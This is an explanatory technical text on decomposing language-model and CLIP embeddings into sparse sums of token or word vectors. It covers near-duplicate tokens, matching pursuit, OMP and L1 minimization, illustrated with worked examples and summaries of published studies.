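Real vocabularies contain many tokens that differ only in spelling conventions. Calvin University's *Demo of Logits and Embeddings from a Language Model* computes the dot products between the vector for "her", preceded by a space, and the vectors for all the other tokens in a vocabulary of 50,257. The ten highest scores belong to "hers", "herself", and four spellings each of "her" and "she", which differ in capitalization and in whether they start with a space.

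*On the Effect of (Near) Duplicate Subwords in Language Modelling* (Schäfer, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) treats tokens as near-duplicates if they differ only in spaces, capital letters or a plural ending. By this definition, near-duplicates make up 35% of the vocabulary of Llama 1 and 2, 39% of Gemma 7B's, 43% of GPT-4's and 46% of Claude 2.1's.

To see how a model handles tokens with exactly the same use, Schäfer and colleagues also gave every token in a 16,000-token vocabulary a twin and chose between the two at random each time the token occurred in the training text. They trained a small GPT-2-style model on 1.2 billion tokens and found an average cosine similarity of about 0.8 between twins, and more for frequent tokens. The twins start from different random vectors and converge during training.

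An exact method could distinguish these twins because their vectors still differ. But the difference is meaningless, because a coin toss decided which twin appeared. The spark theorem would imply that a list containing one twin is unique, even though the list with the other twin describes the same content.

Natural variants are less interchangeable than artificial twins. When Schäfer and colleagues merged the near-duplicates in an ordinary vocabulary, the model got considerably worse at predicting text. A capital letter may mark the start of a sentence or a name, and a plural ending changes the number, so the choice between variants carries some information. The cosines between natural variants are therefore probably lower than those between artificial twins with the same amount of training.

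*Kronecker Embeddings* proposes computing input vectors from the spelling of tokens, and for comparison it examines the trained input tables of six models, including Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-3-1B and DeepSeek-V3. The cosine between *run* and *RUN* was about 0.5. For 20 test words, an average of 46% of the five nearest tokens were the same word with different capitals, spaces or punctuation, compared with practically none in random tables of the same size. The test words came from only four families, such as *compute* and its relatives, so the 46% is a rough guide to the whole vocabulary. Even one pair with a cosine above 1/3, such as *run* and *RUN*, limits the coherence guarantee to decompositions into a single token.

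### Shared directions

The tokens *run* and *RUN* have a cosine of 0.5 after the average token vector is subtracted from every token vector. *Kronecker Embeddings* reports that without this step, unrelated tokens also have high cosines, because all token vectors share a large common component. In GPT-OSS-120B, the average vector has a length of about 22, roughly a hundred times its length in the other models.

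A component shared by all token vectors lowers the coherence limit. If it accounts for a third of each vector's squared length and the remainders are perpendicular to one another, every pair of tokens has a cosine of 1/3. The formula then guarantees uniqueness only for decompositions into a single token.

An analyst can repair this. Write each token vector as m + uᵢ, where m is the average and uᵢ is what is specific to token i. Then

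e = Dx = (x₁ + … + x_V)m + x₁u₁ + … + x_Vu_V.

The same weights decompose the embedding over the specific parts, with m added to the dictionary as one more entry. A list of ten tokens becomes a list of eleven entries, and the large cosines that came from m alone disappear.

Directions that only some tokens share are harder to remove because they are part of what the tokens mean. Kozlowski and colleagues found that three components account for 40% to 55% of the variation in their words' positions on the 28 scales of meaning. If the scales were unrelated and varied equally, any three would account for about 11%. In one of their examples, moving the vector of *winter* towards *beautiful* also made the model associate *winter* more with *kind*. A decomposition can therefore partly make up for leaving out one favourable word by giving more weight to another. These figures describe positions on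 chosen scales, so they don't show how much of a whole token vector this could replace.

*Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) approximates each token vector by a weighted sum of its nearest neighbours and compares the weights across models. For most tokens, the weights are very similar. The paper does not compare the sizes of the approximation errors, but the similar weights suggest that the language largely determines how neighbouring tokens can substitute for one another. If so, repeating a decomposition with another model's token vectors may confuse the same tokens, and agreement between the two decompositions would be weaker evidence than it seems.

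### Tokens that training barely touched

Some tokens have vectors that are close together because the model never learned anything about them. The tokenizer's vocabulary and the model's training text can come from different sources, so the vocabulary may include tokens that never occur in training. Each training step adjusts the output vectors of all tokens, including those that are not the correct next token. Tokens that are never correct receive similar adjustments throughout, so their output vectors end up pointing in a similar direction (Land and Bartolo, 2024, *Fishing for Magikarp*).

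Land and Bartolo use that direction to find them. They tested 999 suspicious-looking tokens in GPT-2 medium, using repetitive prompts that make the model very likely to repeat a normal token. The model assigned a probability below 1% to 49 of them, including "InstoreAndOnline" and "externalToEVA". In most models, such tokens make up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary.

These tokens can invalidate a guarantee for the whole dictionary but cause few problems in practice. In models with separate tables, the input vector of an unused token can shrink towards zero during training. If it reached exactly zero, the spark would be 1, because any weight on that token would leave the sum unchanged. But an analyst can delete the token, and the guarantee then depends on the spark of the remaining dictionary. Deleting 49 of 50,257 tokens loses almost nothing, whereas deleting all case and spacing variants would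 remove a large part of the vocabulary, along with distinctions that the model uses.

### How many lists fit approximately

Activations and text embeddings need not be exact sums of a few token vectors, so an analyst who wants a short list may have to accept some error. Once error is allowed, a list that is unique at zero error may have many alternatives. Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov (2006), in *Stable Recovery of Sparse Overcomplete Representations in the Presence of Noise*, note that finding sparse representations is generally unstable under noise, but establish that it can be stable if the list is short enough and the dictionary has a favourable structure.

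Near-duplicate tokens make the correct decomposition harder to identify. If two token vectors have length 1 and a cosine of 0.95, moving a weight of 1 from one to the other changes the embedding by a distance of only 0.32, compared with 1.41 if they were perpendicular.

Suppose an embedding is exactly the sum of ten perpendicular token vectors of length 1, so its squared length is 10. If we replace one of the ten with a substitute of length 1 that has cosine 0.95 with it and is also perpendicular to the other nine, the best weight for the substitute is 0.95. The squared error is then 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975, slightly less than 1% of the embedding's squared length.

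If each of the ten tokens has three such substitutes, each place in the list has four options, which gives 4^10 = 1,048,576 lists. Suppose also that what each substitute adds to its original is perpendicular to all ten originals and to what the substitutes in other places add. The errors then add up, so even a list that replaces all ten tokens has an error of 9.75%, and every list keeps at least 90% of the squared length.

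The number of rivals falls quickly as the substitutes get less similar. The following table shows how many lists have an error of at most 10% under the same assumptions.

| Cosine of substitute and original | Error per replacement | Replacements that fit within 10% | Lists within 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.975% | 10 | 1,048,576 |
| 0.9 | 1.9% | 5 | 81,922 |
| 0.8 | 3.6% | 2 | 436 |
| 0.5 | 7.5% | 1 | 31 |

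The artificial twins of Schäfer and colleagues correspond to the row for 0.8, and *run* and *RUN* to the row for 0.5. There can therefore be a million rivals only if the substitutes are closer than these averages. But the table counts only lists that exchange one token for another, and there are also lists that replace one token with two, or three tokens with two others.

This result also depends on the assumption that the remainders are perpendicular. If each substitute is the capitalized form of its original, and capitalization always adds the same direction, then replacing all ten tokens adds that direction ten times, and the errors are no longer independent. Even with the best weights, the list then accounts for only 48% of the squared length, compared with 90% when the remainders are perpendicular. Variants that differ in a consistent way are therefore easier to tell apart in a long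 list than in a short one.

How much the alternative lists matter depends on the substitutes. If the substitutes are all spellings of the same ten words, the million lists give a reader the same description, and an analyst could merge the variants after the decomposition without retraining the model. If the substitutes are different words with overlapping meanings, two lists within the same error tolerance may have no words in common.

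## How the search method selects the tokens

When several short lists fit an embedding about equally well, the search method determines which one the analyst sees. Finding the shortest list that fits, which would be the most natural choice, usually takes too much computation. Researchers therefore use faster methods, which don't always return the same tokens.

### Why finding the shortest list is hard

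An exhaustive search would try every token, then every pair, then every group of three, and so on. At a billion groups per second, checking all groups of ten tokens in GPT-2 medium would take about 10^24 years.

A better method could skip most of the groups, but the problem is NP-hard, like computing the spark. A fast general method would also solve a large class of other problems that have no known fast method.

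One of these is a puzzle called exact cover. The player gets 3m objects and a collection of triples of them, and has to find m triples that together contain every object exactly once. The puzzle becomes a decomposition problem if each triple is represented by a vector with 3m coordinates, with a 1 for each of its three objects and a 0 everywhere else, and the embedding is the vector of 3m ones. With six objects, for example, the triples {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6} become (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1), which add up to the embedding.

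Each triple affects only three coordinates, so an exact decomposition needs at least m triples. If it has exactly m, no two of them can overlap, because an overlap would leave some coordinate at zero. Those m triples solve the puzzle. A fast method for finding the shortest decomposition in every dictionary would also solve every exact cover puzzle.

This result is about the worst case. A language model's token vectors weren't chosen to make the search hard, and faster methods may well find the shortest list for many embeddings. But an analyst usually can't check whether the list a method found is the shortest.

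### Ranking by inner product

Three token vectors of length 1 are enough to compare the methods: a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1) and c = (0.8, 0.6). The embedding is e = a + b = (1, 1).

The simplest method computes the dot product, also called the inner product, of e with every token vector and ranks the tokens by the result. Here a and b score 1 and c scores 1.4, so c comes first although it is not part of the sum. If all token vectors have length 1 and the embedding is a sum with weights x₁ to x_V, then

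score of token i = xᵢ + (the sum, over all other tokens j, of xⱼ × the cosine of i and j).

Token c has zero weight in the sum, but its score includes 0.8 from a and 0.6 from b. A token can therefore reach the top of the ranking just by resembling several tokens in the sum.

### Matching pursuit and its variants

Matching pursuit, which Stéphane Mallat and Zhifeng Zhang introduced in 1993, uses the ranking to select only one token at a time. It starts with an empty list and a residual equal to the embedding, and then repeats three steps:

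1. Compute the dot product of the residual with every token vector.
2. Select the token whose dot product has the largest absolute value, and add that dot product to its weight.
3. Subtract the token's vector, multiplied by the dot product, from the residual.

The search stops when the residual is small enough or the list has reached a chosen length. In the example, the first token is c with weight 1.4, which leaves a residual of (−0.12, 0.16). The second is b with weight 0.16, and the third is a with weight −0.12. The residual is then zero, and the result is 1.4c + 0.16b − 0.12a. The embedding contains a with a weight of 1, but matching pursuit gives it a negative weight to correct for using too much c.

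Orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP) avoids such corrections. It selects tokens in the same way, but after each selection it recomputes the weights of all selected tokens to make the residual as short as possible. After selecting c and b, it gives c a weight of 1.25, because the first coordinate requires 0.8 × 1.25 = 1, and b a weight of 0.25, to supply the rest of the second coordinate. The result, 1.25c + 0.25b, is exact, so the search stops after two tokens.

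Gradient pursuit replaces this full recomputation with an adjustment that takes less compute. It changes each selected token's weight in proportion to that token's dot product with the residual, using the step size that shortens the residual most. In the example, the second adjustment gives 1.4c + 0.16b, the same as matching pursuit after two steps. If the analyst keeps adjusting without adding a third token, the weight of c falls to 1.304 and then to about 1.269, and the two weights approach OMP's 1.25 and 0.25.

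The saving is small for a single short list, because every method still compares the residual with all 50,257 token vectors at each selection, which takes about 51 million multiplications in GPT-2 medium. It matters more for long lists and many embeddings. Researchers also use gradient pursuit on language model activations.

All three methods have non-negative versions. These select only tokens with a positive dot product and keep the weights from falling below zero.

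### Minimizing the total weight

L1 minimization, which picks the exact decomposition with the smallest total of absolute weights, does not build a list token by token. If t is the weight of c, the exact decompositions of e are

(1 − 0.8t)a + (1 − 0.6t)b + tc.

The L1 norm is 2 for a + b, where t = 0. It falls by 0.4 for every unit of c until t = 1.25, where the weight of a reaches zero and the norm is 1.5. Beyond that point, the weight of a is negative and the norm rises again. The norm is therefore smallest for 1.25c + 0.25b, which is also OMP's result. Requiring non-negative weights doesn't change this solution, because none of its weights are negative.

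Requiring non-negative weights matters for other embeddings, such as b − a. This embedding has an exact signed decomposition, but with non-negative weights the closest approximation is b alone, which misses half of the squared length. The two versions are almost the same problem computationally, because a signed list is a non-negative list over a dictionary that also contains the negative of every token vector. Both are linear programs, which general methods can solve efficiently.

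To allow for some error, researchers usually minimize a combination of error and L1 norm:

‖Dx − e‖² + 2λ(|x₁| + … + |x_V|).

The number λ sets how strongly the method penalizes weight. At the minimum, each token on the list has a dot product of exactly λ with the residual (or −λ, if its weight is negative), and no other token has a larger one in absolute value. In the example, the list is empty if λ is 1.4 or more. Between 0.4 and 1.4 it contains only c, and below 0.4 it contains c and b. At λ = 0.2 the solution is 1.125c + 0.125b, with smaller weights than in the exact decomposition because of the penalty.

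| Method | Result for e = a + b | Length of the residual |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking by inner product | c (1.4), then a and b (1 each) | Not defined, because scores are not weights |
| Matching pursuit, three steps | 1.4c + 0.16b − 0.12a | 0 |
| Orthogonal matching pursuit | 1.25c + 0.25b | 0 |
| Gradient pursuit, two steps | 1.4c + 0.16b | 0.12 |
| L1 minimization, exact | 1.25c + 0.25b | 0 |
| L1 minimization, λ = 0.2 | 1.125c + 0.125b | 0.22 |

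### Why OMP and L1 minimization both choose c

OMP chooses c first because c is the single token that best describes e. Its cosine with e is 0.99, compared with 0.71 for a and b. OMP never removes a token from the list, so it chooses the second token to fit the residual that c leaves, (−0.12, 0.16). This residual has a larger component along b than along a, so OMP chooses b second.

L1 minimization does not depend on the order of selection, but it favors c. Since c = 0.8a + 0.6b, one unit of weight on c replaces a total of 1.4 units on a and b. This exchange lowers the total weight, so the method shifts weight to c until a has none left.

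Tropp's *Greed is Good* turns this into a general test. The test approximates each token outside the true list as well as possible by a weighted sum of the tokens on it, then adds up the absolute values of the weights. If the total is below 1 for every outside token, both OMP and exact L1 minimization recover the true list. The total for c is 1.4, so the test doesn't guarantee recovery here.

Judged by length, 1.25c + 0.25b is as good as a + b, because both use two tokens, and no uniqueness guarantee covers two-token lists in a plane. In three dimensions, however, both L1 minimization and OMP can miss a shorter list. Suppose the dictionary contains a, b and three other tokens spaced evenly around the direction of a + b, each with a cosine of 0.9 to it, and none in the plane of a and b. Then a + b is the only exact list of two tokens. But the three surrounding tokens also sum to e when each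 has a weight of about 0.52. These weights total 1.57, compared with 2 for a + b, so L1 minimization returns all three tokens. OMP starts with one of the three, because each scores 1.27 while a and b each score 1, so it can't reach a + b in two steps.

### Writing words as sums of other words

*Word Equations* (Templeton, 2020) applies L1 minimization with signed weights to the 300-dimensional fastText vectors of 30,000 English words. The dictionary consists of 3,000 lower-case nouns, verbs and adjectives, which Templeton selected to be similar to many words but different from one another, plus 11 vectors for grammatical properties such as plural, past tense and capitalization.

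Templeton handles grammar separately because, in early experiments, every dictionary word had picked up part of the target word's grammar. He made the grammatical vectors perpendicular to one another and removed their directions from the 3,000 dictionary words. To decompose a target word, the method computes its dot product with each grammatical vector and uses the result as that vector's weight. It then subtracts the weighted vectors from the target word and runs L1 minimization on the remainder.

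The equation for *carbon* contains nine words and all 11 grammatical vectors. It begins with 0.79 × *nitrogen* + 0.30 × *fossil* + 0.13 × *wood* + 0.11 × *global*. Most of its terms make sense, but some equations contain terms that are hard to explain, such as −0.25 × *papal* in the one for *autistic*.

Templeton gives no rule for removing a target word from the dictionary. *Nitrogen* is in the dictionary, so the remainder of its vector points in exactly the same direction as its own entry, and the L1 solution would be *nitrogen* alone. Whether a word gets an informative equation therefore depends on whether it is one of the 3,000 dictionary words.

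Templeton tested the lists with a strong and a weak penalty on weight. In the table below, "list" means the weights themselves served as the word's vector, and "sum" means the 300-dimensional vector that the weighted words add up to.

| Vectors | Average nonzero entries in the list | Word analogies | Film reviews | Question types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original fastText | – | 88% | 85.4% | 84.2% |
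| Weak penalty, list | 127 | 50% | 87.5% | 86.2% |
| Weak penalty, sum | 127 | 83% | 85.1% | 81.4% |
| Strong penalty, list | 20 | 20% | 86.5% | 84.0% |
| Strong penalty, sum | 20 | 33% | 83.0% | 75.8% |

The lists did well at classifying film reviews and questions, even though they reproduce the original vectors imperfectly. This may be partly because a list has about 3,000 entries, so a simple classifier can fit ten times as many coefficients as with the original vectors. Analogies, such as *man* is to *king* as *woman* is to *queen*, require the exact word as the answer, so errors in reproducing the vectors matter much more.

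Templeton also showed people four words that had high weights on the same dictionary word, and one that did not belong. They identified the odd word 80% of the time, or 84% when they saw the dictionary word as a hint. When the test used the original coordinates instead, they identified it only 31% of the time. The dictionary words are therefore reasonable labels for groups of words, but the test doesn't show that the equation for any single word is the right one.

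In the conclusion, Templeton warns that the method can assign "very different sparse vectors to similar dense vectors", but the paper does not measure how often this happens. Analogy accuracy drops from 83% with the sums to 50% with the lists, which is consistent with this problem because two lists with no words in common have a cosine of zero even if their sums are close. Templeton attributes the drop more generally to noise in the cosines of sparse vectors.

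With OMP, a small change in the embedding can abruptly change the decomposition. In the vocabulary of a, b and c, the embeddings (3.01, 1) and (3, 1.01) are only 0.014 apart. For (3.01, 1), a has the highest score by a margin of 0.002, and OMP returns 3.01a + b. For (3, 1.01), c has the highest score, and OMP returns 3.75c − 1.24b. Only b appears in both decompositions, and its weights have opposite signs. Exact L1 minimization gives about 1.7a + 1.7c in both cases. When its solution is unique, the weights change continuously with the embedding, but they can change quickly if the dictionary contains near-duplicates.

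### Describing images with words

The same approach can describe images. OpenAI's 2021 model CLIP maps images and captions to vectors in one shared space, so an analyst can write an image's embedding as a sum of word embeddings. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024) did this in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, using L1 minimization and non-negative weights. Their dictionary has 15,000 entries in 512 dimensions. These are the 10,000 most common words and 5,000 most common two-word phrases from a large collection of image captions that remained after they removed entries until no two had a cosine above 0.9.

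The search excludes negative weights because they are hard to interpret. A negative weight on a word is not equivalent to a positive weight on its antonym, because the two words' vectors don't point in opposite directions. Across 71 pairs of antonyms, the average cosine was 0.72 before centring and 0.14 after it, whereas opposite vectors would have a cosine of −1.

The method relies on embeddings being approximately additive. Bhalla and colleagues tested this by joining two captions into one text. The best weighted sum of the two captions' embeddings had an average cosine of 0.88 with the embedding of the joined text, which leaves about 23% of that embedding's squared length unexplained. For two images combined into one picture, the cosine was about 0.76 and the unexplained share about 42%.

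Most images needed only 5 to 20 dictionary entries. To measure how much information the sums preserve, Bhalla and colleagues used them in place of the original embeddings and assigned each image to the class name with the closest embedding. With 20 to 35 entries per image, accuracy fell from 90% to 86% on one dataset, from 67% to 66% on another and from 92% to 83% on a third, and stayed at 96% on a fourth.

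The sums were much worse at reproducing the embeddings themselves. Their cosine similarity with the originals was often no higher than that of sums built from a dictionary of 15,000 random vectors. Bhalla and colleagues think this is because CLIP also encodes things words do not capture, such as lighting or camera position. Even a good fit would not have been evidence for the words, because random vectors fit about as well. The classification results are better evidence, since the random dictionary did much worse at classification.

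Setting the weights of "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero in the decompositions of celebrity photographs lowered accuracy at recognizing whether someone wore glasses from 88% to 69%, but lowered accuracy at recognizing gender only from 97% to 96%. These two words therefore carried much of the information about glasses and little about gender.

Bhalla and colleagues measured how changes to the method affected accuracy, the cosine with the original embedding and the similarity of the words to human captions. They did not test whether an image keeps the same words when the settings change. These results don't establish that it does, because two different lists of words can have the same accuracy.

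### Key tokens at the top of a ranking

For text embeddings, simply ranking tokens by dot product is already informative. In *A Text is Worth Several Tokens*, Nie, Zhang and Wu (2024) took text embeddings from eight models based on large language models and computed their dot products with the output table of the underlying language model. For the question "What diseases are parrots prone to?", the highest-scoring tokens included "disease", which is related to a word in the question, and "birds" and "suscept", which do not appear in it.

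On 10,000 Wikipedia texts, the ten highest-scoring tokens usually included at least one from the text. This test is easy because a token like "the" counts as a success, and most of the underlying language models also passed it without any training for embeddings. A stricter test takes as many top tokens as the text has distinct tokens and measures how many of them appear in the text, and this overlap was low for all eight models. The ranking therefore finds some of a text's important tokens but doesn't recover the text.

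The top tokens also depend on the instruction the model receives. For "I really enjoyed the movie last night", one model's top five tokens were two spellings of "movie", plus "cinema", "movies" and "watched". When Nie and colleagues put an instruction to classify emotions before the sentence, the top five were three spellings of "joy", plus "happiness" and "Love". The model computed a different embedding in each case, so neither list is wrong.

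Language models that have not been trained to produce embeddings tend to rank common, uninformative tokens first. Nie and colleagues traced much of this to the direction that accounts for more of the embeddings than any other. When they shifted all embeddings by the same amount along this direction, more meaningful tokens rose to the top. The shift changes a given token's score by the same amount for every text, so it can reorder the list without adding any information about the text.

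Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings*, looked for the cause in the output table. They used singular value decomposition to split the embedding space into perpendicular directions, ordered by how strongly the output table amplifies them. They built an embedding whose scores match the frequencies of tokens in ordinary text, removed one direction at a time, and measured how much the scores of the 100 most frequent tokens changed. Removing the most and least amplified directions changed these scores the most.

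Their filter removes these two ends of the range. They applied it to a Llama-3.1-8B embedding of a short text about the logit lens. Before filtering, the top six tokens were "the", "a", "in", "that", a comma and a quotation mark. After filtering, the top six included "activations" and "representations", and none of the original tokens.

Filtering also made the embeddings more useful. In the best case, it raised a small Qwen model's average score on 49 datasets from 46.0 to 52.6, with half as many dimensions. Removing half of the coordinates at random lowered performance, so having fewer dimensions doesn't explain the gain. At least for the untrained embeddings, the most prominent tokens in the raw ranking seem to have hurt performance.

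The scores in these rankings can't serve as the weights of a decomposition because they include overlap between tokens, as with c above, which ranking doesn't remove. This overlap is why several spellings of "movie" can appear together in a top five. Suppose two spellings have vectors of length 1 with a cosine of 0.95, and they score 10 and 9.5. After matching pursuit selects the first, the second's score against the residual is 9.5 − 0.95 × 10 = 0. The second spelling scored highly only because it is similar to the first, so a decomposition can leave it out.

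A ranking also has no residual, so an analyst can't tell how much of the embedding the top tokens explain. Nie and colleagues built a search system that kept only the top 1,000 to 3,000 tokens of each document and retained about 80% of the original performance, but that is far too many tokens to read as a description.

### How the settings change the list

Even with a fixed search method, the analyst has to choose how many tokens to allow, whether to subtract an average, how to scale the vectors, and which words to include.

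OMP only adds tokens, so a short list is always the beginning of a longer one. The best list of a given length need not contain the best shorter list. For e = a + b, the best single token is c, but one of the exact two-token lists does not contain c. How much the length matters depends on the task. Templeton's shorter lists were much worse on the analogies but almost as good on the film reviews. Bhalla and colleagues trained classifiers on CLIP embeddings of one image dataset and tested them on the sums. The classifiers reached 96% accuracy with 3 entries per image and 97% with 117.

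**Centring.** Centring removes shared components by subtracting the average token vector from the dictionary and the average embedding from the embeddings. In the small vocabulary, suppose that all embeddings are sums of two different tokens and that the three possible pairs are equally common. If m is the average of a, b and c, the average embedding is 2m, and

e − 2m = (a − m) + (b − m) = −(c − m).

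After centring, L1 minimization with signed weights returns "minus c", the shortest description of the embedding. With non-negative weights, it returns a and b, the tokens that were in the sum. The effect is this extreme only because the vocabulary has three tokens, so excluding one is the same as including the other two.

Bhalla and colleagues directly compare two descriptions of one real vector, the average of their image embeddings. With the uncentred dictionary, the description was "closeup", "flickr" and "posed". With the centred dictionary, it was "flickr", "posed", "pics", "angle view" and "last post". The lists share two of their six distinct entries, and all six relate to photographs or websites, so a reader would draw roughly the same conclusion from either list. However, the comparison covers only one vector, which has little specific content.

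The selection depends on the lengths of the token vectors as well as their directions. If the vector of a were three times as long, a would score 3 instead of 1, and OMP would select it first. L1 minimization would also switch to a and b, because a would need only a third of its former weight. Templeton therefore rescales the dictionary vectors to length 1, as do Bhalla and colleagues. The length of the embedding matters too if λ is fixed. At λ = 0.2, the list for e contains c and b, but if e is scaled to a quarter of its length, the list contains only c.

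**Vocabulary.** Without c in the dictionary, every method would have returned a + b. Real vocabularies also contain words that combine the meanings of others. Bhalla and colleagues suspect that their lists contain few adjectives because a noun such as "lemon" expresses "yellow" and "fruit" in one word. When they replaced their 10,000 most common words with 10,000 from a different set of captions, classification accuracy and cosine similarity to the original embeddings hardly changed. A vocabulary of 5,000 words lowered the accuracy but not the similarity. On a dataset with many animal species, adding the class names to the dictionary raised accuracy considerably, since few common words or two-word phrases can describe a "red-breasted merganser".

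## Recovering the tokens of a known text

When an embedding comes from a known text, the analyst can decompose it without using the text and then check whether the decomposition contains the same words. The easiest version of this test uses embeddings that are sums of word vectors.

### Sums of word vectors

White, Togneri and colleagues (2016), in *Generating Bags of Words from the Sums of their Word Embeddings*, added up the word vectors of each sentence and used a greedy algorithm to recover the bag of words from the sum. They reported success on a large corpus but described the demonstration as qualitative.

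They also proved that finding the bag whose sum is closest to a given vector is NP-hard, as is finding the shortest decomposition. Their proof uses the subset sum problem, which is to decide whether some of the whole numbers in a given set add up to zero. For example, the set {−7, −3, 2, 5, 9} contains −7, 2 and 5, which add up to zero. As shown earlier, whole-number weights generally make the exact answer unique, but that doesn't make it easy to find.

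If no two bags of words have exactly the same sum, any method that returns non-negative whole-number weights and a residual of zero has found the original words. This makes a correct answer easy to recognize, even for an analyst who hasn't seen the text. On a computer, "zero" means "within rounding error", so the check is less reliable for long texts, whose sums are close to those of more other bags.

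Arora, Khodak and colleagues (2018), in *A Compressed Sensing View of Unsupervised Text Embeddings, Bag-of-n-Grams, and LSTMs*, ran the test with L1 minimization. Compressed sensing is the study of how to recover a long, sparse list from a few weighted sums of its entries, and a text's word counts are such a list. The texts came from two collections of film reviews. SST consists of single sentences, and the IMDB reviews are on average more than ten times as long. Arora and colleagues embedded samples of these texts in 50 to 1,600 dimensions and looked for each embedding's exact decomposition with the smallest L1 norm. They scored the result by F1, which combines the share of returned words that were in the text with the share of the text's words that were returned.

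One experiment compared word vectors trained on Amazon product reviews with random vectors. The training gives similar vectors to words that occur near each other. In the random vectors, all coordinates had the same magnitude, and each was equally likely to be positive or negative. The trained vectors needed only half as many dimensions as the random ones for near-perfect recovery.

Arora and colleagues found that, in 200 dimensions, trained vectors were better than random vectors at recovering real documents but worse at recovering collections of words picked at random. *A Survey on Compressive Sensing* (2019) uses the same task, recovering word counts from a text's embedding, to compare standard compressive sensing recovery methods.

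### Why trained vectors do better on real texts

This result is the opposite of what the guarantees based on coherence and restricted isometry would suggest. Training pushes the vectors of related words together, which raises the coherence, and a few close pairs are enough to invalidate both guarantees. But the guarantees cover every possible list of k words, and real texts are a tiny fraction of these lists.

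Arora and colleagues use a condition that applies to one set of words at a time. It requires a vector h whose dot product is exactly 1 with the vector of every word in the text and below 1 with the vector of every other word in the vocabulary. Geometrically, a hyperplane passes through the text's word vectors, and all other word vectors lie on the same side of it as the origin.

Suppose the vector h has a dot product of 1 with the vector of each word in the text and less than 1 with every other word vector. If the text has word counts x and embedding e, the dot product of h with e is the sum of the counts. Any other non-negative decomposition y of e gives the same dot product, but each outside word it uses contributes less than its weight. If y uses any outside word, its weights must therefore add up to more than those in x. If the text's word vectors are also linearly independent, no other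 decomposition uses only the text's words, so non-negative L1 minimization returns exactly x.

Consider the small vocabulary a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1) and c = (0.8, 0.6). For a text of a and b, h has to be (1, 1), and the condition fails because the dot product of h with c is 1.4. This is why L1 minimization chose c in the earlier example. For a text of b and c, h is (0.5, 1), and its dot product with a is 0.5, so L1 minimization recovers any text that uses only b and c. It also recovers any text that uses only a and c.

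Suppose that the word c often occurs with a and with b, but a and b rarely occur together. Training would then place c between them, as it is here. The common pairs, a with c and b with c, can be recovered, while the rare pair, a with b, cannot. In a large vocabulary, words from the same text tend to lie close together, which makes them easier to separate from all the others. Randomly chosen words come from different regions, with many other words between them.

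The condition depends on which words occur in a text, not on how often, so repeating a word doesn't make the text harder to recover. Unlike the spark, the condition can be checked efficiently for a given text. Arora and colleagues checked it for 500 documents from each collection and found that the trained vectors were more likely to satisfy it than the random ones. They give an intuition for the role of training, but not a proof.

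The results also depend on the search method and on how researchers trained the vectors. OMP did poorly with trained vectors, probably because its guarantees require low coherence. A version that excludes negative weights and recomputes its selection at every step did almost as well as L1 minimization on the main set of trained vectors, but poorly on GloVe, a popular set of word vectors with a similar training objective. *On the Compressed Sensing Properties of Word Embeddings* (Khodak, 2018) compared several training methods in 300 dimensions. The type of vector from the main experiment was the most efficient, and the only one that worked well without being rescaled to length 1.

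Even perfect recovery gives only a bag of words, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" look the same. Arora and colleagues therefore added coordinates for groups of neighbouring words, computed by multiplying the word vectors coordinate by coordinate. Multiplication also ignores order, so both sentences still give the same pairs, *dog*–*bites* and *bites*–*man*. The extra coordinates do separate many other texts that have the same words. However, the trained vectors no longer had an advantage in recovering these groups of neighbouring words.

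### Pooling after the context has changed the vectors

Modern text embedding models also often end by averaging one vector per token, a step called mean pooling. But before this step, the encoder's layers have changed each token's vector according to the other tokens in the text.

The final vector of the token at position t is vₜ + cₜ, where vₜ is the token's fixed vector and cₜ is what the context has added. The embedding is the average of all the vₜ plus the average of all the cₜ. If the second average were zero, the methods above would apply. Otherwise, any exact decomposition of the embedding over the fixed token vectors also has to account for the second average, so the text's token counts are no longer one of the exact decompositions.

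*Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations* (Tehenan, Natarajan and colleagues, 2025) decomposes the token vectors before pooling. It approximates each token's final vector by a weighted sum of at most five directions, called atoms, from a dictionary learned from data. Because averaging is linear, the sentence vector is approximately a sum of the same atoms, each with its average weight across the tokens.

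The experiments covered three embedding models and 20,000 English sentences with about 140,000 tokens. The best run used only 64 atoms for all-MiniLM-L6-v2, whose embeddings have 384 dimensions, so the dictionary was not overcomplete. If its atoms are linearly independent, a sum of them has only one decomposition. However, all such sums lie in a 64-dimensional subspace, and any part of an embedding outside that subspace becomes reconstruction error.

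Many of the atoms corresponded to grammatical roles. For one atom, whose top words included "technical" and "major", 92% of the tokens it responded to were adjectives modifying a noun. Others responded mainly to surnames or numbers. This is partly because the training objective rewarded atoms from which a classifier could predict part of speech and grammatical role.

Tehenan and colleagues measure an atom's contribution to a sentence by multiplying the atom's average weight by its dot product with the sentence's embedding. If the decomposition is exact, these contributions add up to the squared length of the embedding. Nouns, verbs and proper nouns contributed most and punctuation contributed little. Some contributions were negative because the atoms are not at right angles to one another and partly cancel.

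The method needs the token vectors, so someone who has only the finished embedding cannot use it. The average also doesn't show whether an atom's weight came from a moderate weight on every token or a large weight on one. It is less sparse than its parts, because with five atoms per token and about seven tokens per sentence, it can involve up to 35 of the 64 atoms. Tehenan and colleagues call the work a proof of concept, and its limits include the small number of models, the size of the corpus and the restriction to mean pooling. They looked for grammatical features and did not try to recover the words.

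### SONAR and the dog-to-cat shift

SONAR, which Meta released in 2023, has a decoder that turns embeddings back into text. The encoder has 24 layers and computes a vector with 1,024 coordinates for each token. A pooling step combines these vectors into one of the same size. The decoder, also with 24 layers, receives only this vector and a token for the output language, and generates the text one token at a time. Meta trained the model mainly for translation, so the same embedding can be decoded into different languages.

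Participants in an AI safety training programme ran small experiments on SONAR in 2025 to test whether one can edit a text by adding vectors to its embedding. They subtracted the embedding of "x x x dog x" from that of "x x x cat x", where x is a filler token, and added the difference to the embedding of "dog a bit dog b". The decoder returned "cat a bit cat b", replacing both occurrences of "dog".

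They then computed the difference between the embeddings of "dog x x cat x" and "dog x x dog x". Adding this difference to another embedding changed only the "dog" in fourth position. For example, "dog is happy dog now" became "dog is happy cat now".

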